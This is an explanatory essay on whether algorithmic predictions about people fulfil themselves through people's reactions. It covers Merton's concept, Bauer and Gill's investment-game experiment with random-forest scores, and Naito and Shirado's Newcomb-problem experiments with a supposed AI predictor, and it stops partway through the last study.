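# Whether AI predictions about people come true because people react to them

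## What it means for a prediction about a person to fulfil itself

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because someone made it or made it known, and would not have come true otherwise. A self-defeating prediction fails because the person it concerns reacts to it. Sociologists have written about both since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in relation to banks, schools and whole social groups. Employers, lenders and judges now consult algorithmic scores that predict what a particular person will do, and regulators increasingly want people to learn their scores, which they can react to once they do.

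*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) describes a hiring manager who has an algorithmic score marking a job applicant as a future low performer. The manager hires the applicant anyway and afterwards tells them about the score, because disclosure rules require it. Suppose that a year later the new employee's work is poor. The software may have detected something real about them, or they may have concluded that the firm expected little and so made little effort. Either way, the personnel file would show a low score followed by poor performance.

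### Merton's definition and its four elements

The term comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which then "makes the originally false conception come true". A "definition of the situation" is, roughly, what people take to be the case. Merton's main example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, enough depositors believe the rumour and queue for their money, and the bank fails. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton also mentions a student who is so convinced of failing an exam that they spend their study time worrying, and then do badly. The student is a better model for the new employee than the bank is, because the person the prediction is about is also the one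 who makes it come true.

The word "false" in the definition is hard to apply to some predictions. On the employee's first morning, "this person will be a low performer" is not clearly false, because there is no performance yet for it to be false about. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) avoids this problem by referring to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. In Biggs's example, a police force attacks an unruly crowd, which then fights back. We can ask whether the crowd would have gone home if the police had not attacked, even though it may make no sense to ask whether it was peaceful all along.

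King and Mertens (2023) divide the idea into four elements in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. They mostly have a second party in mind, such as a teacher or a police captain, but the elements also apply to the employee.

A prediction can fulfil itself only if somebody first treats it as credible, meaning as information they could rely on. Good evidence is one reason to do so, but the predictor's reputation or the lack of any other prediction can be enough. The employee may have no idea how the software works and still take the score seriously because the firm does.

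Somebody must then use the prediction, which King and Mertens call "employing" it. Forming an expectation from it can be enough. The employee uses the score when they judge from it how much work the firm can reasonably want from them.

The outcome must also be sensitive to that use, as an employee's effort is and their height is not. King and Mertens distinguish substantive sensitivity, where the thing itself changes, from interpretive sensitivity, where only the measurement of it changes. Suppose the employee works exactly as they would have anyway, but the manager remembers the score and marks them harshly. The appraisal is then low, as predicted, only because the manager's marking changed.

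Last, the predicted outcome has to occur because of how somebody used the prediction. If the employee's figures for the year collapse because of an illness in spring, the score was right by coincidence.

### What would have happened had the prediction stayed hidden

The "because" in that last element raises the question of what the employee would have done if the manager had not shared or acted on the score. If the employee would have done well, King and Mertens call the prediction transformative. They call it operative if the score caused the poor year but the year would have been poor anyway. For example, an employee might slack off because of the score but would have lost interest in the job by the summer in any case. King and Mertens count this as genuine self-fulfilment, reasoning that a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another.

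That seems right as an account of causes, but it is little use to an experimenter. If the outcome is the same with or without the prediction, comparing people who saw it with people who did not will show no difference. Experiments can test only the stricter sense, in which the prediction would otherwise have failed.

Researchers test whether a prediction fulfils itself by comparing groups, since nobody can observe the same employee over the same year both with and without the prediction. Biggs takes the design from placebo research, in which experimenters convince one randomly chosen group of patients that an inert substance is a painkiller, leave a second group untreated, and compare the pain that each reports. This is hard to carry out because people do not reliably believe what experimenters tell them. In one caffeine experiment that Biggs cites, a third of the participants who received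 a placebo, and were truthfully told so, still thought they had taken caffeine. Biggs therefore treats experimental results as a lower bound on the effect of belief. The same caution applies to experiments with scores, because a participant who suspects that the researchers made up the score has hardly received a prediction.

The apparent effect of a prediction also depends on the comparison chosen. Merton, in a footnote on what he called the "suicidal prophecy" (the self-defeating kind), compares people's behaviour with what it would have been had nobody made the prophecy. Biggs compares it with behaviour under a different belief. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose employees who never hear of a score average 60 points on their appraisals, employees with a low score also average 60, and employees with a high score average 70. Comparing low with high shows a ten-point gap,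 but not whether low scores reduced appraisals or high scores raised them. Comparing both groups with the employees who never heard of a score shows that high scores raised appraisals by ten points and low scores had no effect.

People involved in a self-fulfilling prediction rarely apply this test. Biggs's definition requires that at least some of them mistakenly think the belief merely reflected how things already were. Driving on the left in Britain therefore does not count, since drivers know they do it because they expect others to. The employee's manager, by contrast, looks at the poor year and thinks the software merely predicted it. Merton had already noted that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof. The moral criticism in King and Mertens starts from the same problem, since a prediction that comes true gives nobody a reason to look for the error.

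### Three routes from a prediction to behaviour

A prediction is disclosed if the person it is about sees it before acting, as the new employee did with the score. Its content can then affect that person directly, because they may take it as a standard, an insult or new information about themselves.

A person may also know only that a prediction exists. The firm might announce that it has run all its recruits through a performance model but keep the results to itself. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments on this situation that used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take one closed box, or that box plus a sure dollar. They heard that an AI system had already predicted their choice, but not what it had predicted, and that the closed box held money only if the system had predicted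 they would take it alone. They gave up the sure dollar more often than people who believed that a random device had determined the contents. Such a reaction makes the hidden prediction true only if it matches what was predicted.

The remaining way a prediction can fulfil itself is by changing how other people treat the person it is about. In a 1968 school experiment that King and Mertens describe, researchers told teachers that certain pupils were about to bloom intellectually, but the researchers had picked those pupils at random. Eight months later, the pupils' IQ scores had risen more than their classmates' had. The proposed explanation is that the teachers had treated them differently.

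Like the teachers, lenders who charge a "risky" borrower more and police who patrol a predicted hotspot can make a prediction come true through their own actions. A separate question is whether a prediction comes true because the person it is about reacts to it, whether they have seen it or merely know about it. The two routes can mix. In Bauer and Gill's case, the employee knows the score and knows that the manager saw it and hired them anyway. The employee therefore also learns something about what the manager wants, but the reaction is still the employee's own.

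### Moving towards a forecast and making it true

Much confusion in this subject comes from treating a forecast that moves behaviour towards itself as the same thing as a forecast that fulfils itself. Suppose a lender announces how many of 100 borrowers will repay. Let *f* be the forecast, *h* the number who would repay if the forecast stayed hidden, and *a* the number who repay after the announcement. Behaviour moves towards the forecast when *a* is on the same side of *h* as *f* is. The forecast is self-fulfilling when *f* matches *a* but not *h*, and self-defeating when *f* matches *h* but not *a*.

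| Forecast (*f*) | Would repay if hidden (*h*) | Repay once announced (*a*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 will repay | 60 | 66 | Behaviour moves towards the forecast, which is still wrong |
| 80 will repay | 60 | 80 | Self-fulfilling |
| 80 will repay | 60 | 52 | Behaviour moves away from a forecast that was wrong anyway |
| 60 will repay | 60 | 52 | Self-defeating |
| More than half will repay | 48 | 52 | Self-fulfilling |

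If a lender forecasts that 80 borrowers will repay, when only 60 would have done so without the announcement, and 66 then repay, the announcement has reduced the lender's error from 20 to 14. The forecast looks better than it deserves to, but it is still wrong. Defiance defeats a forecast only if the forecast would otherwise have been correct. If the borrowers resent the forecast of 80 so much that only 52 repay, they have defied it but not defeated it, because only 60 would have repaid without the announcement.

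A yes-or-no forecast, by contrast, can fulfil itself by changing the outcome only slightly. Four extra borrowers who repay are enough to make "more than half will repay" true. The same applies to one person. If a firm counts any appraisal score under 50 as low performance, a prediction of low performance fulfils itself when it leads an employee who would have scored 52 to score 49.

Broad categories can also hide a reaction completely. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another player who has no say. Their AI tool predicted whether a player would give at most a quarter of the money, a quarter to a half, or more than half. Players who saw their forecast tended to give less, but they did not leave the predicted range to any significant degree.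 Somebody who would have given 45 per cent but gives 30 after seeing a forecast of "a quarter to a half" has reacted, but the forecast is right either way, so it has neither fulfilled nor defeated itself.

Researchers do not always distinguish between a prediction that shifts behaviour and one that comes true as a result. Bauer and Gill use "self-fulfilling prophecy" for any shift in the direction of the forecast. In their experiment, people could return between 0 and 30 units of money to an investor, and the forecast concerned whether they would return more than 10. They returned 12.15 on average with no forecast, and 10.45 with a forecast of 10 or less that they knew the investor had not seen. The average moved most of the way to 10 but stayed above it, and it cannot show how many individuals crossed that threshold. Naito and Shirado likewise describe a self-fulfilling pattern in a five-round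 version of their task, where the supposed AI made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent as people adapted, so about four in ten predictions were still wrong at the end.

For a single person, we may be able to say only that the prediction changed the odds. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, recasts the subject in terms of probability. Suppose that employees like ours have a 30 per cent chance of a bad first year, and a 45 per cent chance once they have seen a low score. Of 100 employees who see a low score, 45 have a bad year. If seeing the score never prevents a bad year, 30 of those 45 would have had one anyway and the score made the difference for the other 15, but nobody can tell from the files which 15 they were.

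Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, performativity, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) applies when a prediction influences the thing it predicts. The paper treats self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples. There is also mathematical work on whether a forecaster can account for the effect of announcing a forecast and still get it right.

### Three views of the reaction

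Researchers disagree about what the new employee is likely to do. Bauer and Gill argue that people move towards a score they are shown because it changes their second-order beliefs, meaning what they think others expect of them. This is partly due to anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to the first figure or label a person sees, so an employee labelled "low performer" sees a low bar. It is also partly due to moral wiggle room, uncertainty about others' wishes that lets a person act selfishly without feeling guilty. A manager who hired the employee despite the label perhaps does not mind much about performance. Naito and Shirado argue that merely expecting to be predicted changes how people reason about their choice, before they have seen any score. Gorny and colleagues start from reactance, the urge to act against something felt as a threat to one's freedom to choose. An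 employee who feels this urge works late to prove the software wrong, which Gorny and colleagues call a "self-defying prophecy".

The most obvious disagreement is about the direction of the effect, since the same low score could worsen one employee's work and improve another's. It is less clear what the employee has to believe. They may not need to think the predictor is especially good, because in Naito and Shirado's experiments the people who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than the people who kept it. It is also not settled whether AI matters much, because a human expert's forecast may work in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from short tasks for small sums. Bauer and Gill's participants spent about ten minutes on theirs and earned $3.26 on average, whereas a job can last for years, with colleagues, contracts and promotions that might weaken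 or strengthen the effect.

Whether predictions fulfil themselves affects how to read a predictor's track record. A firm that tells recruits their scores and later checks those scores against appraisals is partly measuring the effect of telling them. To find out how large that effect is, the firm would need some recruits who never learned their scores, which it can't have if a rule requires telling everyone.

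## The case that people move towards a score they are shown: the investment-game experiment

The main evidence that people move towards a score they see comes from Bauer and Gill's investment-game experiment. They used a short game for money, which let them control who knew about which score. A real firm would be a poor place for this experiment, because a manager who ignores a low score may have noticed something promising in the applicant that also affects the applicant's later work.

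### The game and the score

In the investment game, an investor starts with 10 units of money and either keeps them all or hands them all to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, the money triples to 30 units, and the borrower can return any amount *x* between 0 and 30. The investor ends up with *x* and the borrower with 30 − *x*, so the investor gains by investing if the borrower returns more than 10.

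Borrowers don't have to return anything. If everybody cared only about their own money, and knew this about each other, borrowers would keep all 30 units and investors would never invest. How much borrowers actually return depends on fairness, guilt and what they think the investor expects. A prediction could plausibly change any of these.

Bauer and Gill recruited 707 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and excluded 141 who failed an attention check. The remaining 566 all played the borrower. The investors were 25 people who had made their choices in an earlier pilot study, so a borrower's decision could change what a real person earned. Each unit was worth ten US cents.

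Before the game, borrowers answered questions about 15 personal traits without knowing why, so they had no reason to distort their answers. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, used 12 of these traits to predict only whether a borrower would return more than 10 units (a favourable prediction) or not (an unfavourable one). Bauer and Gill had trained it on 1,048 records of students at a German university who had played a similar game. It was right about 63 per cent of the time on test data, a figure the borrowers did not learn.

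Borrowers in the baseline condition heard nothing about a prediction. In the private condition, borrowers dealt with a prediction that they knew the investor had not seen. In the public condition, they knew that the investor had seen it before deciding whether to invest. (Two further groups faced predictions from human experts.)

In both the private and public conditions, borrowers stated how much they would return if the forest had made a favourable prediction about them, and how much if it had made an unfavourable one. Only then did they learn which prediction it had made, and their answer for that one determined the payments. Economists call this the strategy method. Since borrowers did not know which answer would count, they had a financial reason to take both seriously.

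After stating their repayments, borrowers guessed how much an investor who had handed over the money expected back. They earned two extra units if the guess was within five units of the investor's real expectation. This guess is the borrower's second-order belief.

### What borrowers returned

| Condition | Prediction | Average repayment | What borrowers thought the investor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
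| Baseline | None | 12.15 | 12.56 |
| Private | More than 10 | 13.22 | 13.96 |
| Private | 10 or less | 10.45 | 9.14 |
| Public | More than 10 | 13.45 | 13.76 |
| Public | 10 or less | 9.13 | 5.79 |

Average repayments moved towards the prediction in all four cases. The change was largest when the prediction was unfavourable and the investor had seen it. Borrowers then returned 3.02 units (about 30 cents) less than in the baseline, which took the average below 10, the threshold in the prediction. Repayments varied a lot between borrowers, so this drop was roughly half a standard deviation.

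In the private condition, the borrower sees the score but the investor does not, so the borrower cannot infer from the decision to invest what the investor thought of the score. Any difference between this condition and the baseline must therefore come from the borrower's own knowledge of the score, and any further difference between the private and public conditions must come from knowing that the investor has seen it too.

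Borrowers with favourable predictions returned 13.22 units when only they knew the score and 13.45 when the investor knew it too, which is not a detectable difference. With unfavourable predictions, repayments fell by 1.70 units when only the borrower knew the score, and by another 1.32 when the investor also knew. Bauer and Gill attribute the first fall to anchoring and the second to moral wiggle room.

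### Anchoring on the label

A borrower in a one-off game with a stranger has no firm idea of how much the investor could reasonably want back. The prediction is the first indication they get, and it acts as an anchor. Psychologists disagree about how anchors work. On an older account, people start from the anchor and adjust towards a more plausible answer, but stop too soon. On the now dominant account, people treat the anchor as a plausible answer and so recall whatever supports it. After seeing "10 or less", a borrower might remember times when somebody kept most of a windfall and nobody minded. On both accounts, a low prediction makes the borrower think that others expect less of them, so they return less.

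None of this requires the investor to have seen the score. A borrower in the private condition is like an employee who finds their own low score in a file their manager has never opened.

The anchor would have to be the label, though, meaning the side of 10 on which the forest placed the borrower. It can't be just the number 10, because both predictions contain that number and it is lower than the 12.15 units that borrowers returned in the baseline. If repayments moved towards the number alone, they should have fallen after favourable predictions as well, but they rose. Bauer and Gill do count words and categories as possible anchors.

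The label may also have carried a moral message. Before the experiment, Bauer and Gill (2022, *Mirror mirror in the wall*) registered a plan in which the prediction is about whether the borrower is a "selfish person" and borrowers are told that a reciprocal person typically returns more than 10 units. If the final instructions were similar, borrowers who received a prediction were also given an idea of how decent people play this game, while borrowers in the baseline were not. This can't explain why the two predictions had opposite effects, because it came with both, but it would make the baseline a less clean comparison.

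In the private condition, borrowers' second-order beliefs (their guesses about what the investor expected) fell from 12.56 to 9.14 after an unfavourable prediction. This is strange because the investor had not seen the prediction, so borrowers should have learned very little from it about what this investor expected. Anchoring would explain the fall, because anchors affect people's judgements even when they are irrelevant. But borrowers stated their repayment before their guess, so some may have decided to return less and then reported an expectation to match. The reward for an accurate guess should have discouraged this, but it was only 20 cents, and borrowers could still earn it with a guess that was five units out.

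### Moral wiggle room after an ignored warning

In a 2007 study that Bauer and Gill build on, Dana, Weber and Kuang found that when people can avoid learning how their choice affects somebody else, they use their ignorance as an excuse to choose selfishly. They can still think well of themselves because they never knowingly hurt anyone.

An investor who ignores a bad score can give the borrower a similar excuse to return less. Suppose the investor reads that the borrower will return 10 units or less and hands over the money anyway. The investor may distrust the software, want to show faith in the borrower, or not care much about the money. The borrower can't tell which, but the last explanation is the most convenient, because such an investor won't be disappointed to lose the money. A borrower who settles on that explanation lowers their estimate of what the investor expects and can keep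 more without feeling guilty.

The opposite conclusion would be at least as reasonable. Somebody who invests despite a warning has shown more trust than somebody who invests after a recommendation, and people who show trust generally hope it will be rewarded. Bauer and Gill make this point themselves, and it is partly why they call the borrowers' beliefs opportunistic.

This explanation fits the lopsided results well. An investor who invests after a favourable prediction has followed it, so the borrower has no puzzling decision to interpret in their own favour. That would explain why moral wiggle room added nothing to the effect of a favourable prediction.

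The borrowers may instead have been realistic about what the investor expected. An investor who has read "10 or less" could well expect less than one who has read nothing, and a borrower can work this out without self-deception. Bauer and Gill address a similar possibility, that borrowers sincerely believed the investor did not care about money. If so, they argue, borrowers who thought the investor trusted the predictions should have returned less, because investing despite a warning one trusts is a stronger sign of not caring. In fact those borrowers returned more, perhaps because they saw the investment as a kindness. This result also counts against the idea that borrowers were being realistic, since an investor who trusts a bad prediction should expect even less. But it is only a correlation, because Bauer and Gill did not control what borrowers thought about the investor's trust. Generous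 people may think differently about investors.

Borrowers left much of this wiggle room unused. After an unfavourable prediction in the public condition, they thought the investor expected 5.79 units, but they returned 9.13. If they had returned money only to avoid guilt about disappointing the investor, they would not have returned more than they thought the investor expected. Some other motive, such as a sense of what is fair regardless of expectations, must have kept repayments higher. As a result, repayments fell less than half as far as beliefs did.

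### Whether the effect runs through second-order beliefs

To test whether second-order beliefs account for the change in repayments, Bauer and Gill used a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. They first estimated the effect of each condition on repayments, allowing for borrowers' age, gender, academic achievement, attitude to risk and general reciprocity. They estimated that an unfavourable prediction in the public condition reduced repayments by 2.71 units. When they added each borrower's second-order belief to the regression, the effects of the conditions shrank to almost nothing and were no longer statistically significant.

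This is what one would expect if the score affects repayments only by changing second-order beliefs. Two borrowers who think the investor wants 9 units back should then return about the same amount, whatever their scores.

However, the same pattern would appear if borrowers chose a repayment first and then reported a belief to justify it. Adding the belief to the regression would absorb the effect of the score even though the belief had not affected the repayment. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change second-order beliefs directly, for instance by telling some borrowers what their investor really expected. If the score still changed those borrowers' repayments, it would have to be affecting them through something other than second-order beliefs.

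### Wrong scores moved people and right ones did not

The averages so far combine borrowers whom a prediction described well with borrowers it misjudged. To separate them, Bauer and Gill used a questionnaire item that measured, on a seven-point scale, how inclined people are to repay kindness. The item came from the first questionnaire but was not an input to the random forest. Bauer and Gill classed borrowers at or above the median as reciprocal types and the rest as nonreciprocal.

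A prediction was wrong if it was unfavourable and the borrower was a reciprocal type, or favourable and the borrower was a nonreciprocal type. All borrowers outside the baseline answered for both predictions, so each responded to one right prediction and one wrong one.

Wrong predictions had large effects in the public condition. Reciprocal types returned 13.73 units in the baseline and 9.49 after an unfavourable prediction. Nonreciprocal types returned 9.41 in the baseline and 12.46 after a favourable one. An unfavourable score thus lowered reciprocal types' returns to about the nonreciprocal baseline, and a favourable score raised nonreciprocal types' returns most of the way to the reciprocal baseline. In the private condition, wrong predictions moved each type's returns about 2.4 units towards the prediction.

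The rise among nonreciprocal types matters because it cost them money. Selfishness could explain why people use a bad score as moral wiggle room, an excuse to keep more, but it can't explain why people who usually return 9 units return 12 when a computer predicts that they will be generous. The increase cost them only about 30 cents, though, and they may have wanted to please the experimenters.

Bauer and Gill found no significant effect of right predictions on either type, and all the estimated changes were smaller than one unit. The margins of error were about two units in each direction, so right predictions may still have some effect, but the result suggests that a bad score didn't make nonreciprocal types much more selfish than they already were. Nonreciprocal types lowered their estimates of what the investor expected by roughly a fifth, but they didn't return less. Bauer and Gill suggest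 that people who are already selfish don't need an excuse, or that they see some minimum repayment as necessary regardless of what the investor expects.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the prediction. "10 or less" covers a range, and nonreciprocal types already returned an average of 9.41, so the prediction gave them no lower target. A prediction of "3 or less" might have affected them differently.

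Calling a prediction "wrong" is also an inference, because nobody knows what a borrower in the public or private condition would have returned without a prediction. Bauer and Gill infer it from the questionnaire item, which correctly indicated which side of 10 a borrower would fall on for only 63.4 per cent of the people in the baseline. The comparison between conditions is still fair, because borrowers answered the item before they heard about any prediction. Before seeing the results, Bauer and Gill had also registered their plan to use the reciprocity questions to compare accurate and inaccurate predictions.

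The forest's measured accuracy was higher in the public condition than in the baseline, as one would expect if people's reactions had made some otherwise wrong predictions come true.

### Other explanations for the same repayments

Bauer and Gill do not claim to have proved that anchoring and moral wiggle room are the only causes, and their explanation of the private effect has changed. In a 2021 working paper, they suggested that a prediction can alter people's beliefs about "what kind of person they are". A borrower who hears that they are selfish may start to see themselves as selfish and follow the norms they associate with selfish people.

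Bauer and Gill cast doubt on this explanation in the published article. If borrowers had been learning about themselves, those who trusted the prediction more should have changed their second-order beliefs more, but Bauer and Gill found no such relationship. They argue similarly against the idea that borrowers deferred to the forest as an authority, since borrowers who thought it more accurate did not adjust their beliefs more. Both arguments rely on people's own reports of how much they trusted a system they had just encountered, so they weaken the rival explanations but don't rule them out.

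Bauer and Gill also looked for indirect support in borrowers' personality traits. Earlier research had found that anchors have a stronger effect on people who are open to new experiences or have little self-confidence. In the private condition, wrong scores had more effect on such borrowers. Among reciprocal types, the estimated effect was 5.56 units for those with low self-esteem and 1.53 for those with high self-esteem. The gap for openness was much smaller, at 4.71 against 3.82. Bauer and Gill expected low self-esteem to strengthen moral wiggle room as well, because people with low self-esteem are especially keen to avoid disappointing others, and their results matched this expectation. But if low self-esteem strengthens both anchoring and moral wiggle room, it doesn't help much in distinguishing between them.

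Some borrowers may have resented being misjudged and punished the investor, whom they associated with the machine. Bauer and Gill accept that this could have lowered repayments in the public condition. They doubt it was the main cause, because resentment would give borrowers a reason to return less but not to believe that the investor expected less. They also cannot rule out that people generally like to prove predictions right, but they think this unlikely in a game where people's choices affect their earnings.

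### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the averages suggest. Across all borrowers, favourable private predictions raised repayments by an estimated 1.46 units and unfavourable ones lowered them by 1.40, but each estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, short of the usual 5 per cent. For an unfavourable private prediction, the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 2.9 units to a rise of about 0.15. The evidence is stronger when Bauer and Gill look only at wrong predictions, where the private effects reach the 5 per cent level for both types. That makes sense if correct predictions have no effect, since including them dilutes the average. The case for anchoring on repayments therefore depends heavily on the division into types.

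The strategy method raises a different problem. Borrowers said what they would repay under each of two possible scores, without having learned their own. When asked what they would do if a computer predicted they would be generous, and what they would do if it predicted they would be selfish, they may have felt that the two answers ought to differ. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. A real employee sees only one score and has no such comparison to make.

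Bauer and Gill gave three reasons for the method in their registration. It let them see how the same person would respond to both a right and a wrong prediction, use a real model instead of inventing scores, and collect two decisions from each participant. In the article, they add that borrowers had a financial incentive to answer honestly in both cases, and they cite earlier experiments in support of the method. But a borrower may honestly want to respond differently once both possibilities are in view. Showing each borrower a single score before they chose would show how much of the effect depends on the comparison. This would require invented scores or many more participants, because a model that is right more often than not gives relatively few people a wrong score.

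Moral wiggle room also depends on the investor ignoring an unfavourable prediction, which happened in only 15.4 per cent of cases in the pilot study. In the other cases there was no loan, so no repayment could show whether the prediction was right. Bauer and Gill reply that 15.4 per cent is not negligible, and that organisations often leave the final decision to a person who can overrule the software, sometimes because the law requires it. Even so, the mechanism affects only people who get the job or the loan despite a bad score.

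The borrowers played only once, with a stranger they would never meet. Bauer and Gill chose this design to observe the reaction without the influence of contracts or reputations. They expect smaller effects where people risk legal action or public shame, and suggest that a borrower with a bad score might pay late but would probably not default. A single game also can't show whether the reaction lasts. An employee may forget their score within a month, or may start to measure themselves against a manager's praise instead.

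### The additional borrowers and later repeats

Bauer and Gill collected their data in two rounds. The first, in April and May 2022, was to include about 100 people in each of the five conditions. In July, *Mirror Mirror on the Wall (Additional data collection)* (Bauer, 2022) registered about 200 more, roughly 50 for each of the four conditions that involved a prediction. Bauer added nobody to the baseline because it already had more participants from the first round.

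The larger groups made the estimates more precise, but all the baseline borrowers played in spring and some of the others played in summer, so assignment to the baseline was not entirely random. The two-month gap is unlikely to have made much difference in a ten-minute game. It would be more worrying if the researchers had collected more data because the first results narrowly missed significance, since repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. Bauer does not explain in the public registration why the first round was not enough.

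Bauer and Gill have reproduced the pattern themselves. In another version of the experiment, each participant made decisions for the baseline, private and public conditions, and the results were similar. This rules out differences between people as an explanation, though it makes the contrast between the conditions even more obvious to participants. Bauer and Gill's working paper described the same two effects in 2021, a year before the registered experiment, so those results presumably came from earlier data.

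No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the investment game. The closest later study is Lee's (2024) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, which used a different kind of investing. In it, 238 people invested 10,000 virtual dollars over ten rounds and then read predictions about their future as investors. The predictions supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and a personality test, but Lee had prepared them in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational and would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Those who received the flattering predictions rated them as more valid, personal, reliable and useful.

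Lee did not test whether the predictions changed how people invested, but proposed it for future work. If people act on predictions to the extent that they believe them, Lee's ratings would suggest that favourable scores have the stronger effect, but unfavourable scores had the stronger effect in Bauer and Gill's public condition.

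## The case that expecting to be predicted is enough: the two-box experiments

Bauer and Gill's borrowers reacted to predictions whose content they knew. Naito and Shirado's participants knew only that an AI system had already predicted their choice, so they could not anchor on a label or respond to high or low expectations. If people still behave differently in that situation, merely expecting to be predicted must be enough to affect them.

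Their task was also simpler than the investment game. No second player gained or lost by the choice, so participants had no reason to choose either option out of guilt or fairness.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle behind the task, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In Nozick's version, a person faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other is closed and holds either $1 million or nothing. A being with an excellent record of predicting people has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. The person knows this and must take either the closed box alone (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing).

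Naito and Shirado reduced the sums to a sure $1 and either $3 or nothing, so that they could pay participants real money.

| Choice | AI predicted one-boxing | AI predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

To reason causally is to judge an act by its effects. The contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes pays a dollar more in either column of the table, however good the predictor is.

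Someone using evidential reasoning judges an act by what it indicates about things already settled. If the predictor is usually right, taking only the closed box is a sign that it holds $3, and taking both is a sign that it is empty. Participants who fully trust the predictor ignore the two outcomes in which it is wrong, so they compare $3 with $1 and take one box. This is the narrowing of possible futures that Naito and Shirado describe.

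With a less reliable predictor, the answer depends on its accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the participant makes. On evidential reasoning, one-boxing is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and two-boxing is worth the sure dollar plus 3(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. One-boxing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. For any sure sum *S* and larger sum *L*, the threshold is (*L* + *S*)/(2*L*). Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the threshold is only 0.5005 with Nozick's sums, so a predictor barely more accurate than a coin toss would be enough. With Naito and Shirado's smaller prize, participants need much more confidence in the AI's accuracy to favor one-boxing.

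Nozick favoured taking both boxes and restated his reason in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974. In the letter's example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball in the hope of a longer life. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career cannot change who his father is. He warned that such an example doesn't settle Newcomb's problem by itself, since whatever makes the example clear and Newcomb's problem difficult might also justify different answers.

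Most of the readers who wrote to Gardner disagreed with Nozick. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed ways to cheat or objected to the problem itself. Neal argues for two boxes whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, but accepts that philosophers have reached no consensus after 57 years of debate.

An experimenter can use the problem without settling that debate. When a random device fills the closed box, the participant's choice is no evidence about what is inside, so both kinds of reasoning lead to taking both boxes. They can differ only if the participant thinks that something has predicted the choice. If more people take only the closed box when they hear of a prediction, the increase measures their reaction to it.

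### Experiments before the AI version

Shafir and Tversky ran a similar experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). After dozens of questions about another game, they told 40 participants that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 points or none. Participants were also told that 92 per cent of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17 per cent of two-boxers. The program did not exist, but 65 per cent of the participants took only one box.

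On those figures, evidential reasoning strongly favours taking one box, which would earn 230 points on average, against 62.5 for taking both. Shafir and Tversky nevertheless thought that people were not thinking through each possibility in turn. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by competing, but both do better if both cooperate. Many of their participants competed when they knew what the other player had done, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act as though their choice could influence something already settled, even though they would not say that it could.

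Neal objects that the experiment was not a true Newcomb problem. The stakes were around a dollar, so participants may have cared about things other than money, and they probably spent little time deliberating. It is also unclear whether they had good reason to think the program's record applied to them. Neal also discusses an objection by the philosopher Ahmed, who suspects that participants thought the program detected their initial inclination. If so, they could infer the prediction from that inclination. Their final choice would then give them no further evidence about what was in the box, so even someone using evidential reasoning should take both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think participants understood the program that way.

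Small changes in presentation can also reverse the result. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies of an imaginary game show with a sure $1,000 and a possible $1 million. In the first, 84.8 per cent of 99 people one-boxed, compared with 33.7 per cent of 92 in the second. The second study added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine collected its information before the show. It also asked comprehension questions about cases in which the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about cases in which it was right. However, the studies used different recruitment platforms, and each excluded about 70 per cent of its participants for failing various checks, so the difference may not be due to presentation alone.

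*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that people tacitly treat strongly correlated things as causally connected. On this account, they one-box because they half assume that their choice affects the money, and they stop when a question makes them picture the machine getting it wrong. If that is right, one-boxers are using causal reasoning with a mistaken idea of what causes what, rather than evidential reasoning.

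### An AI system and a random wheel

Naito and Shirado gave participants no information about the AI's accuracy. For Study 1, they recruited 200 people through Prolific, who first passed a comprehension check and answered questions about their moral views and their attitude to AI. Half then saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and the other half saw a random picker wheel. Both groups had to move the cursor over the picture or click on it until a progress bar filled. The instructions made clear that the contents of the closed box were already fixed. In the AI group, 41 per cent one-boxed, compared with 26 per cent in the wheel group.

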